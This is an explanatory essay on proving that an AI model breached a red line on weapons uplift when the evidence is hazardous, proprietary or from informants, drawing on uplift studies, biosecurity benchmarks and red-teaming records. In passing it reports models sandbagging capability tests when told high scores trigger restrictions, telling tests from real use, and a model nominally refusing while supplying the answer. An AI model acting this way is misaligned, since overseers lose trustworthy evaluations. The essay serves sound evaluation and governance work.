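# Proving an AI breach when the evidence is hazardous or proprietary

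## What a breach finding needs and why its proof may have to stay secret

In artificial intelligence (AI) governance, a red line is an agreed limit on what an AI system may do or what people may use it for. A breach finding is a formal statement by a body such as a regulator, court or international inspectorate that a company, government or AI system has crossed a red line. Inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons have made findings about states for decades, and courts and trade tribunals make them about companies. With AI, an accuser can be right about a breach but unable to show the proof. If a model gave someone real help with a weapon, the record of that help would also help anyone else who read it. Other parts of the proof may be a company's trade secrets, and the first hint of the breach may have come from a spy.

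### Red lines and uplift

Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the best-known campaign for such limits, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which opened in September 2025. Its definition covers both "uses" and "behaviors" that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances, and proving a breach takes different evidence for each. Red lines on uses restrict people. A police force can break a ban on mass surveillance with a model that works exactly as its maker intended, so the proof is in the force's own records. For red lines on behaviours, which restrict the system itself, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* gives the example of a model that must refuse all help with biological weapons, even when a user tries to trick it. The essay appears on the AI site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly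 wealthy countries. In this case the evidence is in the model, and anyone with access can look for it.

The wording of a red line also determines what an accuser has to prove. The line on weapons has at least three versions. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from a series of meetings between leading scientists, holds that no AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors" to design weapons of mass destruction. The *Global Call* lists a ban on deploying systems that "facilitate" the development of such weapons, but only as an example of a possible red line. The essay on the OECD site would forbid detailed, actionable assistance to an unauthorised user. A model's output is enough to prove a breach of the essay's version, but it proves very little under the IDAIS version, because the accuser also has to show what people could do without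 the model.

The name for that increase is uplift: how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means, such as an internet search. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a summary of a closed session of 76 experts in London in December 2025, describes how a study can measure it. Researchers compare people working alone with people who have the AI system's help, and with the system working by itself. (The session recommended such studies for manipulation, but the design carries over to weapons.) In its simplest form:

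uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate without it)

Suppose that 4 in 100 novices finish a task with a search engine and 12 in 100 finish it with the model as well. The uplift is eight percentage points, or a threefold increase. The accused will quote the first figure and the accuser the second, and the word "substantially" does not settle which is right. The baseline can also change. If a rival company releases an equally capable model a month later, the first model's uplift over "other available means" may fall to almost nothing, even though that model is the same. A finding about uplift therefore needs a date and a stated baseline.

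### What the accuser has to prove

A claim that a model crossed an IDAIS-style weapons line consists of five propositions, and the claim fails if any of them fails.

1. **Which model was it?** Companies sell several versions under one name, revise them after release and run filters around them. Unless the accuser can tie the test to a particular version with particular safeguards switched on, the company can answer, perhaps truthfully, that it never offered that system to anyone.
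2. **What did it produce?** The answer alone is not enough. A tester who puts half the solution into the question has shown less than one who asked like a beginner, and one alarming answer in a thousand attempts differs from one in two. The record has to include the questions and the failures.
3. **Does the output work?** Models write fluently about things they get wrong. The decisive check would be to follow the instructions, which no responsible tester will do for a weapon, so the proof here is nearly always indirect: expert judgement, or success on a harmless task that needs the same skills.
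4. **Does it add anything?** This is the question of uplift. A correct answer that any student could copy from a textbook adds little.
5. **Which limit does it cross?** The accuser has to name a rule and show that the facts fall under it.

Defining which behaviours count as a breach can be hard. The essay on the OECD site recommends drawing two boundaries, one where a behaviour is clearly acceptable and one where it is clearly not, and then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. It treats self-replication as fairly easy to define, because copying is an identifiable act. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define, because a system that gathers computing power to finish a harmless job might or might not count.

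The doubts about the five propositions also compound, because a breach finding needs all five to be true. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure of each, with independent doubts, should be only 59 per cent sure of the breach (0.9 to the fifth power). To be 90 per cent sure of the breach, the assessor would have to be about 98 per cent sure of each proposition. Real doubts are not independent, since one careful laboratory can settle both the model's identity and its output. Secrecy still weakens the finding, because a reader who cannot inspect the evidence for one proposition has to take it on trust, and can be no more confident in the breach than in that proposition.

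A properly recorded dangerous answer shows that a model can give it, but a clean test is much weaker evidence that it can't. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In some experiments, models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions. An accused company therefore cannot clear itself simply by rerunning the test and getting a refusal.

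Much then depends on who carries the burden of proof. IDAIS puts it on developers, who should demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. The essay on the OECD site takes the same position and compares developers to operators of nuclear plants, who must prove very low failure rates before they start. An accuser would then only need to show a gap in the developer's case, and nobody would have to produce the dangerous text. But according to the same essay, developers probably cannot supply such proof for many current language models. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Those results come close to establishing a breach if developers carry the burden, but they do not establish one if the accuser carries it. A reversed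 burden suits a licensing decision, where an error mostly causes delay. It suits a public accusation against a named company or state much less well, so the accuser must still prove the five propositions in that case.

There is a separate dispute over how much proof is enough. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Several participants in the London session feared that industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" would mean nobody ever dealt with some harms from manipulation. A high standard of proof also rewards concealment, because the party that holds the logs can limit what evidence is available.

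### Three reasons for secrecy

People who withhold evidence about AI systems tend to give "security" as the reason, and the word covers three quite different interests.

The first reason for secrecy is that the proof may be hazardous. If a tester gets a correct, usable weapon plan out of a model, publishing it would endanger people everywhere who have no part in the dispute. Nobody can consent on their behalf, compensation could not repair the damage, and the danger would outlast the case. The remedies are to let very few people read the plan or, better, to test on a harmless substitute so that the plan is never created.

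Trade secrets work differently from hazardous evidence. Suppose the company says its filter was running on the day of the test and the accuser says it was not. Settling the dispute requires the filter's design and logs, which competitors would want to see. Keeping them secret protects the company and its investors, and the company can waive that protection. A court can order disclosure to outside experts who do not work for a rival, and money can at least roughly compensate for a leak.

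Evidence may also have to stay secret to protect what intelligence services call sources and methods, meaning how they learned something. Suppose an engineer tells a foreign service that a government client is using the model in a weapons programme. The service might be willing to disclose the fact, but a date or a turn of phrase could identify the engineer. Secrecy protects that person and the service's future access. The natural remedy is to prove the same fact another way. Inspectors use the tip to decide where to look, then base the case on a document or test that they can show.

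The three interests also require hiding evidence from different people. Hazardous evidence must be kept from almost everyone, though the accused company may already have it in its logs. Proprietary evidence must be kept from the accuser and rival firms, but the accused already knows it. Sources and methods must be kept above all from the accused. A procedure that lets only the company's own engineers read the file would protect its trade secrets but might quickly expose an informant.

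There can also be more than one reason to keep a piece of evidence secret. A description of how a tester got past a model's safeguards reveals the company's design and shows others how to do the same, so the company's consent removes only one of the two objections to publishing it. A company can also falsely call an embarrassing log hazardous, and a government with a weak case can falsely claim that its proof comes from sources it cannot name. Whoever rules on secrecy needs to ask which interest is at stake for each piece of evidence.

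### Four audiences

Whoever makes a breach finding has to convince the accused, the body that decides, other states and the public, but these audiences cannot all see the same evidence.

The accused wants the exact exchange and model version so that its engineers can repeat the test and look for mistakes. It is the most likely to catch an error in the evidence, but it also has the strongest motive to claim one. If the lead came from an informant, the accused may get only a summary.

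The deciding body can see more of the evidence than anyone else if its members accept secrecy rules and some of them understand the science. Even then, an intelligence service may share its conclusion but not its source.

Other states would like to check a breach finding for themselves, but few could. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies. If he is right, the states best able to check a finding about weapons are also home to those most likely to be accused. Sending the full transcript to every government would not solve this, because some of them might want the weapon.

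In November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris, the Paris Call. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" results of model evaluations in a common repository. The public may therefore see nearly all the results for a model that passed, but not the proof that a model crossed a weapons line, because that proof is the sensitive part.

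### Who could make a finding at the end of 2026

As of late November 2026, no international body appears to have the authority to declare that an AI model has crossed a red line. The *Global Call* asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By the middle of that year, more than 300 prominent figures had signed it, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates. The campaign doesn't endorse specific red lines and leaves scientists and diplomats to define them. It acknowledges that "there is no single global authority for AI" and proposes an independent verification body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

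Governments came nearest to the idea in September 2026, when the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models ("frontier" means the most capable). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes its central request, that UN members explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Convening states falls short of declaring a breach, and someone would first have to determine that a model had crossed the threshold. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the call creates no agency, thresholds or testing regime. It counted 22 leaders backing the call at its launch and found none from the United States, China, Britain or France.

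The meetings that followed did not fill the gap. At the Barbados summit, Guterres asked for a common framework on AI risk within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the closing declaration as a political appeal and reports no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The News International's *UN Chief warns AI is outpacing the world's ability to govern it* explains that an earlier UN dialogue, held in Geneva in July, did not aim at a treaty. Talks on autonomous weapons, which do have a treaty framework, ended on 21 November with a promise to work towards an accord by 2028. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) notes that those talks run by consensus, so any one of 128 states can block a text. If a body judging AI breaches followed the same rule, the accused state could veto a finding against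 it.

Britain, Japan and other countries have government institutes that evaluate advanced models, and an international network links such institutes. The Paris Call builds on that network and commits developers to let qualified independent experts evaluate their systems, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out that the French presidency's communiqué gives no timetable or system of sanctions. An institute that depends on a company's goodwill for access can report what it found, but it has no evident power to demand the logs that would show which version it tested.

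Companies also set their own thresholds. According to CFG's *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, 16 organisations made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents contain the most concrete limits available, and participants in the London session wanted regulators to measure companies against them. But the thresholds are awkward as red lines, partly because the companies can change them. The Seoul pledge also concerns risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so reaching a threshold is not a breach if the safeguards are good enough, and an accuser would have to prove that they were not.

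Some participants in London preferred to rely on the existing treaties against biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and ask courts to extend them to AI. Rivals would then not have to negotiate a new weapons ban. But those treaties bind states, so an accuser would still have to connect a model's output and the company that sold the model to something a government did or failed to prevent.

That leaves national authorities, which have acted on their own. Examples are the 2026 tests by the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, and the order against Claude Fable 5, a model made by the American company Anthropic. An accusing state can also publish its own finding, but no other state has to accept it. A government that doubts the finding will first ask for the evidence that the accuser is least able to hand over.

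## Deciding what to withhold, and from whom

An accuser who marks a whole case file secret will also hide things that were never dangerous, such as the name of the rule that the model broke. Sorting the file item by item usually leaves more to show a doubtful government. The accuser first asks which of the five propositions an item supports: the model's identity, its output, whether the output works, the uplift, or the limit crossed. An item that supports none of them can be dropped, which avoids any argument about who may read it. For each remaining item, the accuser works out what harm disclosure would do, who could exploit the item and how long the danger would last. If safer evidence would prove the same thing, it should replace the original, because even documents kept in a safe can leak.

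### A fictional claim, sorted

Suppose a government says that Corvid 3, a model from an invented company called Halden, gave real help with a weapon to a tester posing as a novice. A tip from inside Halden prompted the test. The table sorts the government's six pieces of evidence. A cleared panel is a group of experts who may see protected evidence under binding secrecy rules, and a proxy task is a harmless substitute for the dangerous one.

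| Item | What it helps to prove | Harm from disclosure, and who could exploit it | How long the danger lasts | Safer evidence | Who may see the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | What the model produced, and how much the tester supplied | Other users could reuse the wording to get past the safeguards | Until Halden fixes the weakness | The number of attempts and refusals; a description of what the tester already knew | Cleared panel; Halden's safety engineers |
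| Outputs | What the model produced; whether it works | Anyone trying to build the weapon could follow them | No foreseeable end | A score on a proxy task | The few panel members able to judge them; Halden, if its logs already hold them |
| Expert opinion | Whether the output works; uplift | The reasons would tell a weapon builder which steps to trust | As long as for the outputs | The conclusion alone, with the expert's degree of confidence | Cleared panel |
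| Model version | Which model it was | Would-be attackers would learn which product to try | Until Halden repairs or withdraws it | None needed | Cleared panel and Halden at once; everyone after the repair |
| Safeguard settings | Which model it was, and with what protection | Rivals could copy the design, and attackers could look for gaps | Until Halden redesigns them | An independent engineer's statement that the filters were on | Halden; panel engineers with no ties to a rival |
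| Tip-off | None of the five propositions | Halden could identify the informant | The informant's lifetime | The test itself | The intelligence service |

The last column names people because a single scale from "public" to "top secret" would not work. Halden must never see the tip-off, and the accusing government must never see the safeguard settings.

Two of the rows may be surprising. An expert's written reasons can be more dangerous than the output they discuss, since a report that corrects the model's mistakes gives the reader a better plan. Publishing the model's name while the product is still on sale shows people with bad intentions where to go. Halden might object that a competitor planted the tip-off, and the service could answer the panel on that one point without naming anyone.

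Sorting the evidence also reveals weaknesses in the case. Here the claim of uplift depends entirely on the expert's opinion, because the file has no comparison between people who used the model and people who worked without it. The government should run that comparison before it accuses anyone.

Someone also has to read all the public items together, because facts that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. If the government tested Corvid 3 the day after a small meeting at Halden, publishing the test date could point to the people who attended.

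### How much danger is there in a fact?

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), the standard account of this problem, defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of the types he describes apply to the Corvid file. The weapon instructions are a data hazard, because the harm comes from the specific details. An idea hazard needs no details, because knowing that something is possible can be enough for a capable person to try it. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous option among many, even if all of them are already public.

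Removing details deals with data hazards but does little about idea and attention hazards. A breach finding has to state that a certain kind of model gave a certain kind of help, and that statement conveys an idea and draws attention to it. The remedy is to wait to release the finding until the company has fixed or withdrawn the model. Waiting doesn't help much if anyone can download the model, because old copies stay in use. Bostrom also warns that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary may infer that the hidden information is valuable.

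It is easy to overstate these hazards. Bostrom thinks it is often best to ignore them, and notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) compared what eight AI companies had published about biological risk, and found a good example of a harmless detail left unpublished. For one trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score that people reached with the internet alone. That baseline was 25 per cent, so the threshold would be 125 per cent, which makes sense only if scores can go above 100. Anthropic had not published the range. Ho and Berg accept that the scoring guide itself might be dangerous. But the range of scores would not help anyone build a weapon, and without it readers can do little except trust the company.

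They also point to outside evaluations that did not name the models. Such a report may inform policy, but it cannot support a finding against anyone because it leaves the first proposition unproved.

When it is unclear whether an item should be withheld, there is still reason to withhold it for a short, fixed time. The accuser can release it later if withholding it was a mistake, but nobody can recall a weapon plan once it has been released.

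### The H5N1 papers

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted a paper on the bird flu virus H5N1 to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. Both teams had made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Until then, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread through the air among mammals. The finding was important for pandemic planning, but the details might have helped someone start a pandemic.

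The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed the papers that autumn. In December it recommended that the journals publish them without key details. MDedge, a medical news site, reported that the board was concerned about the methods sections. Everyone would be able to read the conclusions, but only researchers with a legitimate need would get the missing details.

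That second half of the plan failed because no workable system existed for approving researchers across many countries and sending them the details. Months later the board still called such a system a "critical need" and noted that many of the obstacles were legal.

The World Health Organization (WHO) brought the parties together in February 2012. The authors presented unpublished data and cleared up misunderstandings, and the participants favoured eventual publication in full. Both authors then revised their papers. Fouchier's new version made clear that his airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets, according to CIDRAP News' *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*.

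The board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March, received a classified briefing, and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 in favour of publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further revision. The US health secretary accepted the advice on 20 April, as NSABB's *U.S. Government Policies, Materials and Activities* shows. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

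The reversal happened partly because members changed their minds about the facts. The majority concluded that the revised papers did not appear to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority read the same Fouchier manuscript and concluded that it did describe such a virus, and that it could be misused in the near term. All 18 were specialists who had the full text, met with the authors in person and received secret briefings. A panel judging an AI model's output should expect similar splits and should treat its first sorting of the evidence as provisional until it has heard from the people who know the material best.

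Partial disclosure also requires a way to share the withheld part with selected people. The board had a sensible middle option in December, but without a system of controlled access, the only choices were to publish the methods or withhold them from everyone. An AI body that plans to rely on a cleared panel therefore needs to set one up before its first case.

Some board members also feared that redaction would make the United States appear to be withholding information that other countries needed for public health, and that this would damage cooperation on flu. States without advanced AI laboratories could resent a sealed breach finding for a similar reason.

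The argument for secrecy is stronger in AI cases than it was for the flu papers. The majority thought the details of those papers might help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose vaccines. A weapon plan that a model wrote during a test is useful only as proof, so replacing it with a proxy task or an expert's conclusion loses much less.

### When secrecy protects a reputation

Bostrom's list also includes an embarrassment hazard, the damage that people suffer when awkward facts about them come out. Officials can easily mistake this for a danger to the public, or deliberately present it as one. An American study from 2024 may have gone unpublished for this reason, but part of the account relies on anonymous sources.

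The exercise certainly took place. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes it from the organisers' side. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that runs AI tests, held it at the CAMLIS security conference in October 2024. The testers came from the 30 best performers in an earlier online contest, and they attacked systems that four owners had volunteered. This kind of testing is called red teaming, and the testers also had to judge whether a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, was useful for it. The paper mentions only an "undisclosed U.S. government partner", but The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes the event as part of a NIST programme.

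A participant who writes on a Williams College site also states in *unofficial publication* (2025) that the team wrote a report on its exploits and that nobody published it. The participant adds only that this was January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

The motive is much less certain. The Decoder, relaying an investigation by *WIRED*, reports that the teams found 139 new ways around safeguards. Several unnamed people said officials withheld the report to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such work had also been very difficult under President Biden. NIST and its parent department declined to comment.

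Caution about hazards could explain part of the silence, since the report described attacks on systems that people could use. But it would have justified cutting only the descriptions of the attacks. It doesn't explain why NIST could not release the number of successful attacks, or the testers' reported complaint that parts of NIST's own framework were too vague to use, which was embarrassing but not dangerous.

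NIST published a related study a year later, under the Trump administration, so there was no blanket ban on publishing red-teaming results. In the pilot (NIST, 2025), testers tried to make chatbots reveal television spoilers, which stood in for dangerous or private information. NIST could print the testers' instructions in full because the spoilers were harmless.

Publication became harder in 2026. In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* cited unnamed sources who said officials had told NIST's AI testing unit to stop publishing assessments of models. The halt was not complete. In August, Khanna (2026), a member of Congress, complained in a letter that the unit refused to publish findings on content manipulation by Chinese AI, but the letter links to the unit's July assessment of a Chinese model's hacking ability. By November, the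 unit had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

The White House has also withheld the rules for testing. It finalised a voluntary framework for the most capable models in August but had not released it by September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Officials later declined to release key documents about it, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Secret rules are harder to defend than secret evidence, because the public cannot tell whether officials are applying the testing criteria evenly to friendly and unfriendly companies without reading them.

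### Written reasons, expiry dates and a second reviewer

Whoever withholds an item should record which interest secrecy protects, who must not see the item, and why safer evidence would not be enough. NSABB's 2012 report is a good model because it gives the votes and explains both the majority's and the minority's reasons. California's AI law already requires developers to describe and justify their redactions. The deliberations can stay private. Bostrom cites a study that found members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent once they knew that detailed transcripts would be published.

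One way to check an agency's reasons for withholding a failed test is to ask whether it would publish the test if the model had passed. If it would, it needs to explain which part of the failed test is dangerous and publish the rest.

Every restriction also needs an end date. Without one, secrecy can outlast its purpose by decades, as it did with the accident report in the American Reynolds case. The date can depend on an event, such as repairing a safeguard or retiring a model. A weapon plan may never become safe to release, so its end date should trigger a new review, with release only if the reviewers agree.

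The second reviewer should come from outside the body that the evidence might embarrass, and should sort the items before reading the first reviewer's answers. The rule for handling disagreements also matters. Suppose each reviewer wrongly calls a harmless item dangerous one time in five and misses a real danger one time in twenty, and that their errors are independent. If an item is withheld only when both call it dangerous, they will wrongly withhold 4 per cent of the harmless items but release almost 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, because one reviewer's miss is enough to release an item. That may be acceptable for trade secrets. For hazardous evidence, a disagreement should keep the item closed until a third person rules on it, within a deadline of perhaps two weeks.

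## Testing with harmless substitute tasks

In the Corvid example, the safer evidence for a dangerous output was a score on a harmless proxy task. The government could publish that score, and Halden could repeat the test, without anyone producing a weapon plan. But the score is evidence about weapons only if success on the proxy task predicts success on the dangerous one, and an accused company will dispute that first.

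A proxy task bears on only two of the five propositions: whether the output works and whether it adds anything. A harmless request may never trigger the model's filters, so a high score doesn't show that the safeguards would have let a dangerous request through. To show that, the accuser needs a record of what happened to real requests.

### What links the proxy to the weapon

Testers first break the dangerous task into the skills it requires, then look for a safe task that requires the same ones. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) sets out criteria for choosing one, based on a pilot study at Los Alamos, a US national laboratory. The task must stay safe when a beginner gets it wrong, which rules out harmless ingredients that become hazardous when mixed. It should be hard enough that few people manage it without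 AI, because testers cannot detect uplift if everyone succeeds anyway. It should also resemble something a particular kind of attacker would do, and scores should depend on measurements rather than an observer's impression.

A proxy task's resemblance to weapons work doesn't prove that scores on one predict ability at the other, so the link also needs testing. No responsible researcher will run the ideal test, which is to see whether models with high proxy scores also do well at making weapons, but part of the link can be tested safely. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) asked models to write code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA, and marked the code in a simulator. They then gave one model, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a real robot and a standard kit. It succeeded in all three attempts, and sequencing confirmed the result. The experiment shows that the simulator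 task measures some real laboratory ability, though not that the model could have worked alone, because a person loaded the scripts and passed error messages back to it. Experts still have to judge how far success with ordinary DNA indicates an ability to make a weapon.

A score also means little without a human baseline, and baselines are easy to get wrong. Liu and colleagues paid biologists with doctorates or similar experience $200 a task and gave them up to five hours. The experts averaged only 0.20 out of 1 on the robot task. But every task required programming, and some experts lost marks for coding errors in work they would normally do with a design tool or by hand. The models therefore outscored the experts partly because they were better at programming.

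### Compared with what?

Comparing a model with experts shows how good it is, but measuring uplift requires a different baseline. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, use public tools such as a search engine as the baseline. They argue that a study should fix its participants, baseline, scoring and threshold in advance, because otherwise the tester can choose whichever threshold gives the preferred answer.

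Gupta and colleagues divided non-experts into three groups. One planned with the model from the start, one planned without it, and one planned without it on the first day and revised with it on the second. This design separates help with writing a plan from help with improving one. Reviewers then marked the plans without knowing which group had produced them. The model's instructions sometimes earned expert-level ratings, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. The study did not avoid hazardous evidence, because its participants wrote attack plans.

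A baseline can also be another model. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a small trial in which novices planned with either Reflection's new model, Beam, or a rival that was already available, Kimi K3. This design measures what releasing Beam would add when people already have Kimi K3, not how dangerous Beam is. Reflection concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the comparison can't support that conclusion because the sample was small, one result was an outlier, and showing that neither model helps requires a group that uses neither. The dispute over the Government Accountability Office's 2026 tests also concerned baselines, and the Fable 5 case involved a comparison with weaker models.

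The resources that both groups receive matter too. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, did better than those without on seven of eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") tasks. The exception was a long design exercise, in which people without AI scored 0.58 and people with it scored 0.53. Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI didn't help there because they had given every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody needed help to find it. This explanation is tentative, because they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions. But it suggests that a model can appear useless or powerful depending on what other resources people have.

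### Question sets and troubleshooting tests

Question sets are the easiest proxy to run. A tester can use the same questions on dozens of models and publish the scores while keeping the questions private. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and ran four such sets on the newer one. One of them, World Class Biology, has 96 open questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2 per cent and beat every human expert except one who had answered only two questions. This is good evidence that the model knows things a novice would struggle to find, but it doesn't show that a novice would know what to ask for or could recognise a wrong answer.

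Troubleshooting tests resemble laboratory work more closely because they describe a problem with an experiment and ask how to fix it. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical problems that virologists usually learn to solve through experience, but it leaves out overtly hazardous material. According to Ho and Berg, GPT-5.5 scored 52.0 per cent, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. However, the question writers had already noticed each problem and described it in the right technical terms, and a beginner with a ruined experiment may not be able to do either.

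Ho and Berg conclude that a low score on such tests is a good sign, while a high score is ambiguous. But a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying, which is harder to judge when it refuses questions. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent of SecureBio's questions on high-concern pathogens and outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest, though the questions it answered may have been the easier ones. An accuser should report the score both with and without refusals, because leaving them out gives a rough estimate of what the model knows, while counting them as wrong answers gives a better idea of what a user would get.

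Someone also has to read the refusals, because an automatic count would miss some of the help a model gives. In tasks that went beyond questions and answers, GPT-5.5 sometimes declined to help but then supplied much of the correct solution by suggesting an "alternative" that met the original goal. An automatic count would record these responses as refusals. OpenAI had switched off one layer of filters for these tests, so the results describe the model rather than the product that the public later used.

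### Tasks that the model carries out itself

In an agent task, the model uses software tools to finish a piece of work. ABC-Bench, the DNA benchmark that includes the robot, has three such tasks, each matching a step in assembling a DNA sequence. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made no mistakes on the robot task. The experts averaged 0.33 on the task of designing DNA pieces that fit together, while every model scored at least 0.70.

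Agent tasks are attractive for a breach finding because a program marks the work, so an accused company can rerun the test and should get similar scores. But readers need to know how the researchers treated refusals. Liu and colleagues left refused attempts out of the scores. Three models refused every attempt at a task involving the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, so they have no score on that task. The paper's claim that every model beat the median expert on all three tasks therefore can't be true of those three. Claude Opus 4.6 got a perfect score on designing DNA pieces, but only on the minority of attempts that it did not refuse.

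A proxy can also become hazardous itself, as with the task about suppliers' checks, whose prompt Liu and colleagues withheld. Models did worst on this task, which has no published method, and best where they could follow well-documented procedures.

An agent task also does not measure how much a person gains from using the model. SecureBio's plain-language summary, *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, cautions that the benchmark covers a small part of the work and does not show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop. An accuser can use the benchmark to show that a model can do a particular step, but needs other evidence for the rest.

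### Trials in a real laboratory

The Los Alamos pilot tested ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Over three days, they had to put a gene into laboratory bacteria so that the bacteria would make a precursor of insulin. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's ChatGPT o1, and the other five could use only the internet. Three of the five with AI and one of the five without it succeeded on the first attempt. Even if the AI made no difference, a lead at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

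Experts also helped people who got stuck, which makes the comparison less clear. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that researchers should use such studies mainly to record where people fail and how they use the AI. In early sessions, for instance, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. These details help researchers design a better trial, but they would not support an accusation.

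The largest trial so far is much stronger. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use the internet alone or with leading AI models. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks simulated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with materials that a teaching laboratory might use. The researchers registered the design beforehand, and the people judging the samples did not know who had used AI.

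Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the three central tasks, the study's main outcome, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The 95 per cent interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in success, and an accused company could not use it to prove that AI gives no uplift. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

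Because so few people finished, the researchers later combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 per cent probability that the effect is positive. This analysis was not part of the original plan, and it describes single tasks, not the whole sequence. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

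A claim that a mid-2025 model tripled novices' success at this sort of work would therefore contradict the best available evidence. The trial does not contradict such a claim about a model from late 2026, because it did not test one. Reflection reports that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Why the screen and the laboratory disagree

Zhang and colleagues used models from roughly the same period and found much larger uplift. Their 57 novices answered about 5 per cent of questions correctly without AI and more than 17 per cent with it. The paper's summary describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds (correct answers divided by incorrect ones). The ratio of the accuracies is about 3.4. A company's lawyers would quickly find this error, and a breach finding that repeated it would lose credibility, even though the error hardly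 affects the conclusion.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap between the two kinds of study. Experts write most benchmark questions, while novices have to work out what to ask. Novices often can't recognise a bad answer, and in one laboratory task the models frequently recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone work teaches manual technique better than text does. Zhang and colleagues saw a related problem in computer-based tasks, where models working alone often outscored the novices using them.

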